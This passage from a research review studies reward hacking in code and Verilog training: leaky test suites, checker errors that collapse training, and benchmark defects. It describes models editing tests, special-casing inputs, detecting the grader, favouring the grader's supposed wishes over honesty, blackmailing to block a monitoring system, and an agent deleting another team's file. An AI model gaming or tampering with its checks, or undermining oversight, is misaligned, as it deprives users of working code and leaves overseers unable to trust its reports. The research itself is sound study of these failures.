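Zhu and Ranawat did not train a model on their 5,784 pairs. The benchmark's scores come from existing models, so they don't show whether training on these pairs helps with the four unseen kinds of bug.

Other work on repair training gives only indirect evidence. *ARSP* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained a system to repair a faulty design using its specification but no test output. The system splits the design into fragments and repairs those where it finds a bug. It repaired 77.9% of designs that averaged 219 lines and contained one to four planted bugs. This task is close to self-checking because the system must find bugs without a test result, but it is checking code it didn't write.

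However, the training and test bugs were of the same five kinds: wrong operators, numbers, keywords, variable names, and clock or reset edges. Yao and colleagues suggest generating more training data for new kinds of bug. That may work well in practice, but it doesn't test whether the model can find a kind of bug it wasn't trained on.

Repair skills can also fail to transfer to longer designs, even when the bugs are familiar. *VeriDebug* (2025) describes a model trained to locate and correct Verilog bugs in designs that averaged 45 lines and had one bug each. The model repaired only 4.7% of ARSP's longer designs, and only 9.5% of those with a single bug.

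A team could use RTLRepairBench to run a better experiment by training a model on the pairs and comparing its improvement on the 22 behavioural cases with familiar bugs and the 63 with unfamiliar ones. Running the specification-only control before and after training would show how much of the improvement came from writing better designs. One case changes the score on familiar bugs by 4.5 points, so the comparison would need more cases to detect anything but a large difference.

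## An experiment with weak and strong test suites as rewards

One badly timed comparison reversed a result in Zhu and Ranawat's repair tests. Faulty tests may do more harm when they decide the rewards in training. CodeV-R1 improved even though its checker missed 35% of planted errors, but its developers didn't train a second model with a better checker, so nobody knows how much the missed errors harmed its training. An experiment on Python code compares training with weaker and stronger tests by changing only the tests that decide the reward.

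### How often tests in use are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, each with tests and a human-written fix. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 of these tasks and had language models write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the human fix to see whether the two behaved differently.

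Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an average of 57.8% over three runs, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as on the tests. An earlier version of the audit reported rates of 25% to 28.5% across SWE-bench Verified and the training set R2E-Gym. Rajan lowered the SWE-bench figure after finding that the patches counted as wrong on three tasks were actually the human fix. A patch that behaves differently also isn't always wrong. The rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs described in the issue are counted.

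Wrong code also passes tests when nobody is trying to exploit them. Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests, all from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent. A model reviewer, using the results of running the code, judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. In other model reviews, the figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%.

Adding tests is an obvious remedy, but language models often write bad ones. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9% of the new tests with a clear result rejected the human fix. A model then judged whether each test would block the wrong patch it targeted. Rajan could check 61 of the model's positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In one run, the model judged that seven of eight tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

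Tests in use also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded details a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task didn't ask for.

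The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests make a task more likely to be in that group. If all the other tasks were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

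### Random errors and persistent errors

An error rate alone doesn't show how a faulty checker will affect training. Suppose a task has one correct program and one common wrong program, and the model writes each many times.

| Checker | Average reward, correct program | Average reward, wrong program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverses 20% of results at random | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
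| Always accepts this wrong program | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With random errors, the correct program still gets a higher reward on average, so training can favour it after enough attempts, but the persistent error gives both programs the same reward however long training runs.

The difference in the last column is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this J and argues that noise mainly changes the speed of learning as long as J is above 0. But J can be high on average even when the tests make persistent errors on some tasks. If the tests accept every correct answer on 100 tasks, but also accept every wrong answer on 15 of them and none on the other 85, J averages 0.85 across the tasks but is 0 on those 15.

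Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors with an 8B Qwen3 model on MBPP. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for a whole GRPO group with probability p and redrew the errors each time. A reversal turns every advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 20%, the average advantage is 60% of its normal size but still has the right sign. Scores stayed within 1 point of those from error-free training up to p = 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Scores fell substantially at 40%. Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots, the kind a fixed test suite has.

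### One set of tasks, two rewards

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied persistent errors by training models on the same 250 MBPP tasks with rewards from two test suites. The weak suite was MBPP's original tests, about 3 per task, and the strong suite was the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. A program earned the reward if it passed every test in the suite.

Everything else stayed the same, including the prompts, settings and computing budget. Zhang trained each version for 400 GRPO steps with eight answers per group, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Zhang then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B.

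After training, each model wrote eight answers to each of 292 new problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. An answer counted as correct if it passed the extra tests, whichever suite had supplied the model's reward. If anything, this should favour the models trained with the strong suite, because their rewards came from the same kind of test.

Before training, Zhang also measured each task's leakiness by having the untrained model write 16 answers to it. Leakiness is the share of answers that fail the strong suite among those that pass the weak one. For example, if ten answers pass the weak suite and four of those fail the strong one, the leakiness is 0.4.

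Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparisons before seeing the data for them. Under the plan, a loss of more than 1.5 points on new problems would count as harm. Zhang labels results from planned analyses confirmatory and those from later analyses exploratory. The labels matter because a researcher who tries many analyses will probably find a striking result by chance.

### More reward, but little difference on new problems

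The Qwen model earned 8.37 points more training reward with the weak suite than with the strong one. On new problems, the model trained on the strong suite was ahead by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the planned margin. This Qwen comparison is the main confirmatory result. The gap also stayed within the margin for the other two models.

So the extra reward did not reflect extra ability. Anyone following only the training curve would have concluded that the weak suite worked better.

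However, training didn't improve the Qwen model much with either suite. Scores on new problems rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points from using the weak suite would be about a third of that gain, and a loss of 1.5 points would be most of it. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss, but the weak suite could still have noticeably reduced the gain from training.

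There is some exploratory evidence that the strong suite helped mainly on leaky tasks. On the 47 new MBPP tasks with measurable leakiness, the Qwen model scored 1.60 points higher after training with the strong suite than with the weak one, while the other 81 showed almost no difference. This gives a gap of about 0.6 points across the new MBPP tasks, which falls to 0.20 when the HumanEval+ problems are included. But five tasks account for 60% of the gap on the leaky tasks, and the DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern, so the result may be due to chance.

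| | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness before training and false positives during it | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Confirmatory |
| False positives among rewarded answers, leaky minus other training tasks (points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 | Confirmatory |
| False positives verified as wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% | Exploratory |
| Groups whose passing answers were all false positives | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% | Exploratory |
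| Advantage of the strong suite on leaky new tasks (points) | 1.60 | −1.39 | Positive but uncertain | Exploratory |

A false positive here is an answer that passed the weak suite but failed the strong one. The correlations compare rankings, so a correlation of 0.80 means that the tasks with the most false positives in training were mostly the ones that had looked leakiest before training. For the Qwen model, 45.9% of the rewarded answers on leaky tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

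The check is useful in practice because it needs only a few samples from the untrained model. A team could use it to decide which test suites to repair first. In Zhang's data, the 18 worst tasks produced about half of the false positives.

### About half the false positives were wrong code

Failing the strong suite doesn't prove that a program is wrong. Zhang therefore used written rules for each task to classify all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs, and found that 47.57% contained verified errors. The interval around this estimate is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks.

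The share had been 68.84% under the first set of rules. It fell as Zhang found more cases in which the strong suite was at fault or the task was unclear. In one task, a program has to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug, so the strong suite expects 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa". It expects wrong answers in 48 of its 102 tests, so a correct program fails. Other tests used inputs that the task ruled out, or ran so long that a slow but correct program timed out.

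The experiment therefore compares a suite that accepts too much incorrect code with one that sometimes rejects correct code. A suite without either fault might have produced a larger gap, since the strong suite's errors could have made the models trained on it worse.

Zhang also tested whether language models could spot the wrong programs by reading them. Given one correct and one wrong program from the small models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would rate the correct one higher about 89% of the time. For programs it wrote itself, the figure was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. A second model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, showed a similar drop, from 79% to 64%. The two did about equally poorly on each other's programs, which suggests that stronger models' errors are harder to spot, whichever model reads them. These results are exploratory and cover only two models acting as judges.

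### Training selected errors the models already made

GRPO could often have reinforced wrong code. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing answer, every passing answer was a false positive. If only some of the eight answers in such a group pass, all the positive advantage goes to answers the strong suite would reject.

The share of false positives barely changed during training, though it should have risen if the model had learned to exploit the weak suite. Before training, 15.3% of the answers that passed the weak suite failed the strong one. In the Qwen runs, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It fell slightly for the DeepSeek model.

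The wrong programs also looked like ordinary mistakes. On the task with the largest lasting group of false positives, all 55 verified errors were different programs, so the model had not settled on a single wrong program that passed the tests. A search for signs of deliberate exploitation found none.

Zhang then took new samples from the three untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent false positives and kept the samples that passed the weak suite but failed the strong one. On nine of the 11 tasks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common in these samples as after training. The models were making these errors before training, and the weak suite did not catch them. Zhang calls this selection rather than learned exploitation. The evidence is good for these tasks, but all of it is exploratory.

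The training did not teach the models to recognise their errors either. Zhang compared the probabilities that the DeepSeek and Llama models assigned to their own correct and wrong programs, after matching for length. These probabilities distinguished correct programs from wrong ones little better than chance, and training barely changed this. This is to be expected, since a false positive and a correct program both earn a reward of 1.

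### Longer runs and larger models

To test whether false positives become more common only later in training, Zhang ran new 800-step experiments with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds for each suite. Zhang again decided in advance to look for growth in the share of groups whose passing answers were all false positives. None of the 12 runs showed clear growth, and correct answers continued to become more common.

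This is stronger evidence for DeepSeek than for Llama. The DeepSeek runs could probably have detected a rise of about 0.4 percentage points per 100 steps, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of about four points over all 800 steps roughly 63% of the time. Both sets of runs used the same 250 tasks as before, so the longer runs don't show what would happen on other tasks.

The largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and MBPP problems need only short functions. A stronger model might find weaknesses in the tests that these models missed, and a longer program leaves more behaviour untested. Small effects could also add up with more training. Zhang doesn't extend the conclusion beyond this scale.

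*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, reports a larger benefit from better tests. The team trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model to fix issues in whole software projects. When they removed tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them, the model improved more on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and did about as well on SWE-bench Verified. Because the filter removed several kinds of bad task at once, the improvement may have come as much from clearer instructions or fewer rejected correct answers as from fewer false positives.

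### How one word made training collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found much worse effects with models of similar size. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because the correct answer is always known, they could add errors to the checker and still measure true accuracy. The table shows how often a single answer was right after training.

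| Error added to the checker | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

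Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time at the sampling temperature used in training. The "python" error therefore left them far worse than before training. Random errors did much less damage, though the OLMo model still lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because the model wrote different things along with each word. It put "Certainly" at the start of its answer and mostly continued with correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stopped improving because answers with the word earned the reward whether or not they were correct. With "python", the model wrote a short program that it couldn't run, then made up the output. In one example, it gave −33.054 when the correct sum was 79.637.

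Egashira and colleagues measure this with a conditional advantage. They calculate each answer's advantage using the correct rewards, then average it over the answers that contain the word or phrase. A positive value means that these answers tend to be better than others to the same problem. The effect also depends on how often the model uses the phrase before training, as these OLMo runs show:

| Phrase that triggers the reward | Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
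|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases, "reason step by" and "let me verify", were both associated with worse answers, but only "reason step by", the more common one, made training collapse. The model learned to repeat it by copying the prompt over and over. The model dropped "let me verify", probably because the phrase was too rare for the false rewards to outweigh the rewards for correct answers. The negative value for "let me verify" is another reason to treat such remarks as weak evidence that a model has checked its work.

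A checker with a lower error rate sometimes did more harm. OLMo ended up less accurate when the checker accepted near-correct answers on only one side of the correct answer than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided range was half as wide. The one-sided reward probably pushed OLMo's answers consistently too high or too low.

### Habits that earn a reward on every task

The kind of error is a better explanation than model size for why Egashira and colleagues saw collapse and Zhang did not. Model size can't explain the difference, because the 1.7B model collapsed too. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to write it on the next one. In Zhang's experiment, a program that passed one task's weak tests by mistake was usually no help on another task, so no single habit would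 have earned false rewards on all of them.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of 58 studies. They argue that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. However, most of the evidence comes from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used Qwen.

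Hardware testbenches could have either kind of error. A testbench that stops the counter after eight cycles accepts one bug in one circuit, much like a weak MBPP test. But suppose every testbench in a training set resets the circuit once, at the start, and compares outputs only after clock edges. All of them would accept a circuit that resets immediately when the specification requires it to wait for the clock. The model could then earn rewards for the same mistake on every circuit with such a reset. A testbench generator that applies one template to thousands of designs could easily produce a shared gap like this, although none of these studies tested for this in Verilog.

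An accurate checker can limit the damage even if it is too slow to use at every training step. When Egashira and colleagues switched to correct rewards for one step in ten, models that had stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse required correct rewards on every second step. In most cases the models still used the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. For Verilog, formal equivalence checking could supply the correct rewards for circuits small enough to check.

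## Passing the tests while breaking the specification

A testbench with a gap accepts wrong designs along with right ones. A worse fault is a check that requires wrong behavior. Suppose the specification requires a counter that wraps after 9, but the testbench checks for a 10 on the tenth cycle. The correct counter fails, so a model trained with this testbench as its reward is rewarded only for designs that break the specification.

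### Defects in three hardware benchmarks

Such testbenches exist in the benchmarks that researchers use to compare Verilog models. In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) audited VerilogEval, RTLLM and ChipBench, a newer set of design tasks. In 26 of the 236 problems, they found a defect that affects whether a design passes.

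| Defect | What is wrong | VerilogEval (156) | RTLLM (50) | ChipBench (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | The prompt asks for one behaviour and the testbench expects another | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Unreliable | The testbench is faulty, and may reject even the reference design | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | The prompt is unclear and the testbench accepts only one reading | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The defects hardly matter for a VerilogEval score, but they affect nearly half of the ChipBench problems. On RTLLM, one problem is worth 2 points, close to the 2.6 points that VeriPrefer gained there from DPO, so a few defective problems can make it hard to compare training methods.

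### A pulse detector with two readings

One of the ambiguous problems is RTLLM's pulse detector, which should output a 1 for one cycle whenever its input has gone from 0 to 1 and back to 0. It is unclear when the 1 should appear. The table shows two possible designs, with the input staying at 0 in the sixth cycle.

| Clock cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
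| Output in the cycle where the pulse ends | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output one cycle later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both designs find both pulses, but the prompt's example, in which the input 01010 gives the output 00101, matches the first design. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* reports that two models wrote versions with late output, one of them because it stored the output in a register that changes only at the next clock edge. That paper treats the example as decisive and calls the late output a misreading, whereas Li and colleagues classify the problem as ambiguous.

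If the testbench reports a mismatch in cycle 3, a system can move the output one cycle earlier and pass. This change is harmless because the new design also fits the example in the prompt. When the testbench contradicts the prompt, however, adjusting the design until the mismatch disappears moves it away from what the prompt specifies, and the test output doesn't show which of the two has happened.

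### Systems with and without the official testbench

Li, Mandell and Pan measured how often designs pass the tests while breaking the specification. They tested MAGE and ACE-RTL, two systems in which language models write a design, simulate it and revise it. By default, both get feedback from the official testbench, which also determines their final score.

The team's own method instead ties each design to a formal contract. A language model first turns the prompt into this contract, a set of precise conditions written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For the counter, one condition would be that 0 always follows 9. The model then proposes the design in small steps, and the system accepts a step only if Dafny proves that it respects the contract. The method doesn't use the testbench, so a testbench that expects 10 after 9 can't change the design.

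The table shows how many problems each system passed with Gemini 3.8 Flash and with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, in that order.

| System | Official testbench | Contradictory (9) | Unreliable (9) | Ambiguous (8) | No defect (210) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Hidden | 0, 1 | 4, 5 | 2, 5 | 198, 200 |
| MAGE | Hidden | 0, 1 | 6, 5 | 1, 5 | 203, 202 |
| Contract method | Hidden | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 202, 201 |
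| MAGE | Available | 6, 8 | 7, 8 | 6, 7 | 209, 210 |
| ACE-RTL | Available | 4, 8 | 5, 6 | 6, 7 | 209, 210 |
| Contract method | Built into the prompt | 6, 6 | 3, 5 | 7, 7 | 205, 204 |

The two MAGE rows give the most direct comparison. With the official testbench, MAGE passed 6 to 8 more of the 210 problems without defects and 12 more of the 26 defective ones. So most of the improvement came from problems where passing doesn't show that the design is correct. But MAGE had little room to improve on the other problems, since it already passed over 95% of them.

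On the nine problems where the testbench contradicts the prompt, a model can pass only by departing from the prompt. The stronger model did so more often, perhaps because it was better at working out what the testbench required, but nine problems are too few to be sure.

With the original prompts, the contract method passed none of the contradictory problems. This doesn't prove that its designs were right, because a language model writes the contract and can misread the prompt. Li, Mandell and Pan still rely on engineers to review the contracts. A contract also gives no protection if it is wrong. For the last row of the table, the team added a description of the testbench's required behaviour to each prompt and let it override the original. The method then wrote contracts to match and passed six of the nine problems.

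The method can also help find defective problems. The team had it write five varied designs for each problem. On the contradictory problems, all five failed the official testbench, and on the ambiguous ones, at least two of the five differed in behavior. A developer could run this check on training problems and review the suspicious ones before using them for rewards.

### Contradictions made on purpose

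Software researchers have studied the same conflict by creating it deliberately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and uses a language model to alter the tests in one of two ways. If the original test expects `f(2)` to be 4, a one-off change makes it expect 5 instead, while a conflicting change keeps the original test and adds another that expects 5.

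A program that follows the specification fails the tests, so the share of tasks a model passes directly measures how often it cheats. The models were instructed to put the specification first and not to edit the tests. They could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a one-off change and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench, where each task is a single function, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used less obvious tricks, such as writing programs that detect a particular test or give a different answer on the second run.

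A model can pass the contradictory hardware problems with an ordinary circuit, but it can pass these tasks only with a trick. All nine hardware problems come from VerilogEval and ChipBench, whose testbenches get their expected outputs by simulating a reference design. In these nine, the reference is a working circuit that does something other than what the prompt asks for, so a model can pass by building a circuit that behaves the same way. No ordinary function can return both 4 and 5 for the same input, as the conflicting tests require.

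How often models cheat depends heavily on the instructions. The next table gives the cheating rates on LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests.

| Instruction, besides not editing the tests | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the specification and pass all tests | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Follow the specification | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Follow the specification, and stop and explain if a test is wrong | 1% | 33% |

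Conflicting orders don't explain most of the cheating. A model can't fully obey the first instruction, so passing the tests might be an attempt to do what the user asked, but both rates stayed above 85% when the demand to pass all tests was left out. Under the last instruction, cheating can't be an attempt to do what the user asked, and o3 still cheated on a third of the tasks.

### Following a wrong test or tampering with it

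Models can behave in quite different ways to pass a test that contradicts the specification. If nobody has said whether the specification or the testbench takes priority, following the testbench may be a legitimate attempt at the task. Human engineers do this too, for example when they know that the testbench is newer than the document. A model that special-cases the tested inputs produces code that is useless for any other input. Tampering goes further: the model changes the tests or how they report results, so a pass is no evidence about the design.

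| Behaviour | Example with the counter | Evidence in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong test | The testbench expects 10 after 9, so the model builds a counter that runs to 10 | Observed in systems that revise designs using test output |
| Special-casing | The circuit gives the expected values in the tested cycles and is wrong afterwards | Suspected in training but not demonstrated |
| Tampering | The model edits the testbench so that any counter passes | A known risk, with no case reported in the Verilog training studies |

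MAGE and ACE-RTL revised a design until it passed the testbench, as intended. Their results show, at most, good-faith following of the testbench. Both systems used test output while generating code, not for training.

In training, a contradictory testbench would reward the same departure from the prompt, and the model would learn it. VeriPrefer may have created some such testbenches, because the last step in building them fitted the expected results to the original code. Wang and colleagues suspected reward hacking in their PPO run but showed no example. *A Progressive Approach* calls VeriReason "vulnerable to reward hacking" but also shows no example.

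Tampering is unlikely in most of this training because models such as VeriReason and CodeV-R1 have no access to the testbench file. They submit a design, and a separate program simulates it. The risk grows when an agent works inside a project that contains the tests. *GateTruth* (2026), which audits hardware benchmarks, warns that an agent with a limited budget may change the testbench instead of the design. Its own agents could write only to the design file. They were also supposed to be blocked from reading the testbench, but the paper discloses that this restriction was not in force during the reported runs.

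*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) similarly warns that its high scores could have come from fitting the design to observed failures or to quirks of the evaluator, because its agent saw the result of every evaluation. The paper recommends giving agents useful feedback during repair but keeping some checks hidden.

### The same base model with different training

Models can cheat without having learned to do so from a reward. They may copy cheating from examples or misunderstand what the user wants. To show that reinforcement learning causes the cheating, an experiment has to compare models that differ in little besides that training.

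*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as analysing a log or building a data pipeline. The models could do the work honestly or take a shortcut, for example by skipping a required step, reading answers from a file that wasn't part of the task, or altering the scoring. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The difference appeared in all four families of tasks.

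DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly on the base model. Thaman acknowledges that all of their later training differed, so R1-Zero may cheat more because of the reinforcement learning, because it lacks the other training that V3 received, or both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, though Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their training. The result is therefore good evidence about R1-Zero's training as a whole, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on its own.

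Harder tasks led to more cheating. When Thaman made the honest solution harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, R1-Zero's cheating rate rose to 22.3%, and no model's rate fell. The two Claude models' rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small could be due to chance for any one model.

### Two runs that differed only in the check

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each task describes some trains and their cars, and lists which trains go east. The model is supposed to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", but it can avoid this by listing the eastbound trains by name.

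A weak check tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so it accepts the list. A strict check first renames every train and car. The rule about red cars still works after that, but the list fails because it relies on the original names.

The team trained two copies of a 7B Olmo 3 model with the same settings, except that a weak check decided the reward for one and a strict check decided it for the other. To measure cheating, they scored both runs with both checks. In the weak-check run, the two scores stayed close until about step 250. Then the weak check's score kept rising while the strict check's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the strict-check run, the gap stayed near zero.

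This is the most direct evidence that a faulty reward can cause cheating, because nothing else differed between the runs. But it comes from only one run of each kind, with a small model and one type of puzzle. Longer reinforcement learning seems to have had a similar effect on a larger model. Olmo 3 32B never used the shortcut in 1,000 tasks, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more of this training, used it 13 times.

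Helff and colleagues also compared existing models and found no shortcuts in those trained without verifiable rewards. Some models trained with such rewards used no shortcuts either, including the finished 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3.

Listing the trains works on every puzzle, which may be why this shortcut spread while the false positives in Zhang's experiment with weak Python tests did not. In hardware, listing is impractical when a check uses many random inputs, as CodeV-R1's does, because a design would have to store the correct outputs for 100,000 inputs.

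### Siding with the grader

Beyond particular shortcuts, a model could also learn the general strategy of doing whatever it expects the grader to reward. This is hard to detect from its answers, because an honest model would behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If the model cares about what the leadership wants, the first copy should be more honest than the second.

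The models came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
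|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model followed the grader's supposed preference much more closely. The same pattern appeared in a second test, about falsifying reports, and in coding style across 14 sets of tasks. The influence of users, leadership and the law relative to one another changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to any instruction it read.

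The evidence comes from only one run, and the rise in grader-following was clear on some sets of coding tasks but uncertain on others. Højmark and colleagues didn't test what the models do with a wrong unit test. But tests often decide the reward in coding tasks, so a model that favours the grader may try to pass a test even after identifying it as wrong.

### Models that were slow to learn cheating

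Other researchers had trouble producing the behaviour at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems whose checks contain 26 kinds of deliberate weakness. The team trained Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many versions of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the weaknesses very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. Some of the apparent cheating consisted of genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the tests missed.

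EleutherAI then used SFT to teach models 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Unasked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to cheat but differed in how readily they did it, so a result from one model family may not hold for another.

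However, Qwen 3 models can quickly learn to cheat under other conditions. When a coding environment let submitted programs replace the function that graded them, a 4B version went from almost never doing this to doing it on most problems within 200 steps of GRPO. Nothing in its prompt suggested doing so. Every problem had this same weakness, whereas EleutherAI used 26 kinds of weakness, so no single way of cheating always worked. This may explain why EleutherAI's experiment produced so little cheating, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

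Cheating can also start before reinforcement learning. Khalifa (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, reports that models learned to cheat from SFT data in which as little as 1% of the examples contained cheating, and that the behavior resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. Verilog models that learn from a stronger model's answers, as CodeV-R1 did, could pick up cheating the same way. If some of those answers game a test, keeping only the answers that pass will not remove them.

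### Spread to other misconduct

Learning to cheat on tests could affect more than the code a model writes. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who trained models on coding tasks with exploitable checks. The models learned to cheat, and they also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine oversight, though the training had rewarded none of this.

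Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, as in ImpossibleBench, and trained the model with GRPO for 24 steps. They then gave it situations unrelated to programming, such as one where it could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a monitoring system. Misconduct rose in the runs where the model had learned to cheat and stayed level in the others.

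The set-up made cheating very likely, because the system prompt included hints about the exploits and no program could pass the altered tests without cheating. The experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but it gives little evidence of how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training.

The wording of the prompt changed the outcome here too. In some runs, the prompt said that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed about as low as in models that had never learned to cheat. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to game the tests learns to follow its instructions, whereas a model without permission learns to ignore them. If so, whether the prompt permits gaming the tests affects what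 a model learns, even when the code it writes is the same.

The timing of the permission matters, however. Jose and Stastny also tried first training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favorably, but after GRPO it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Inoculation prompting itself may not work either. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), that found no measurable benefit. The method also does not make the model's code correct, because the model continues to reward hack.

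### Cheating rates in current models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using.

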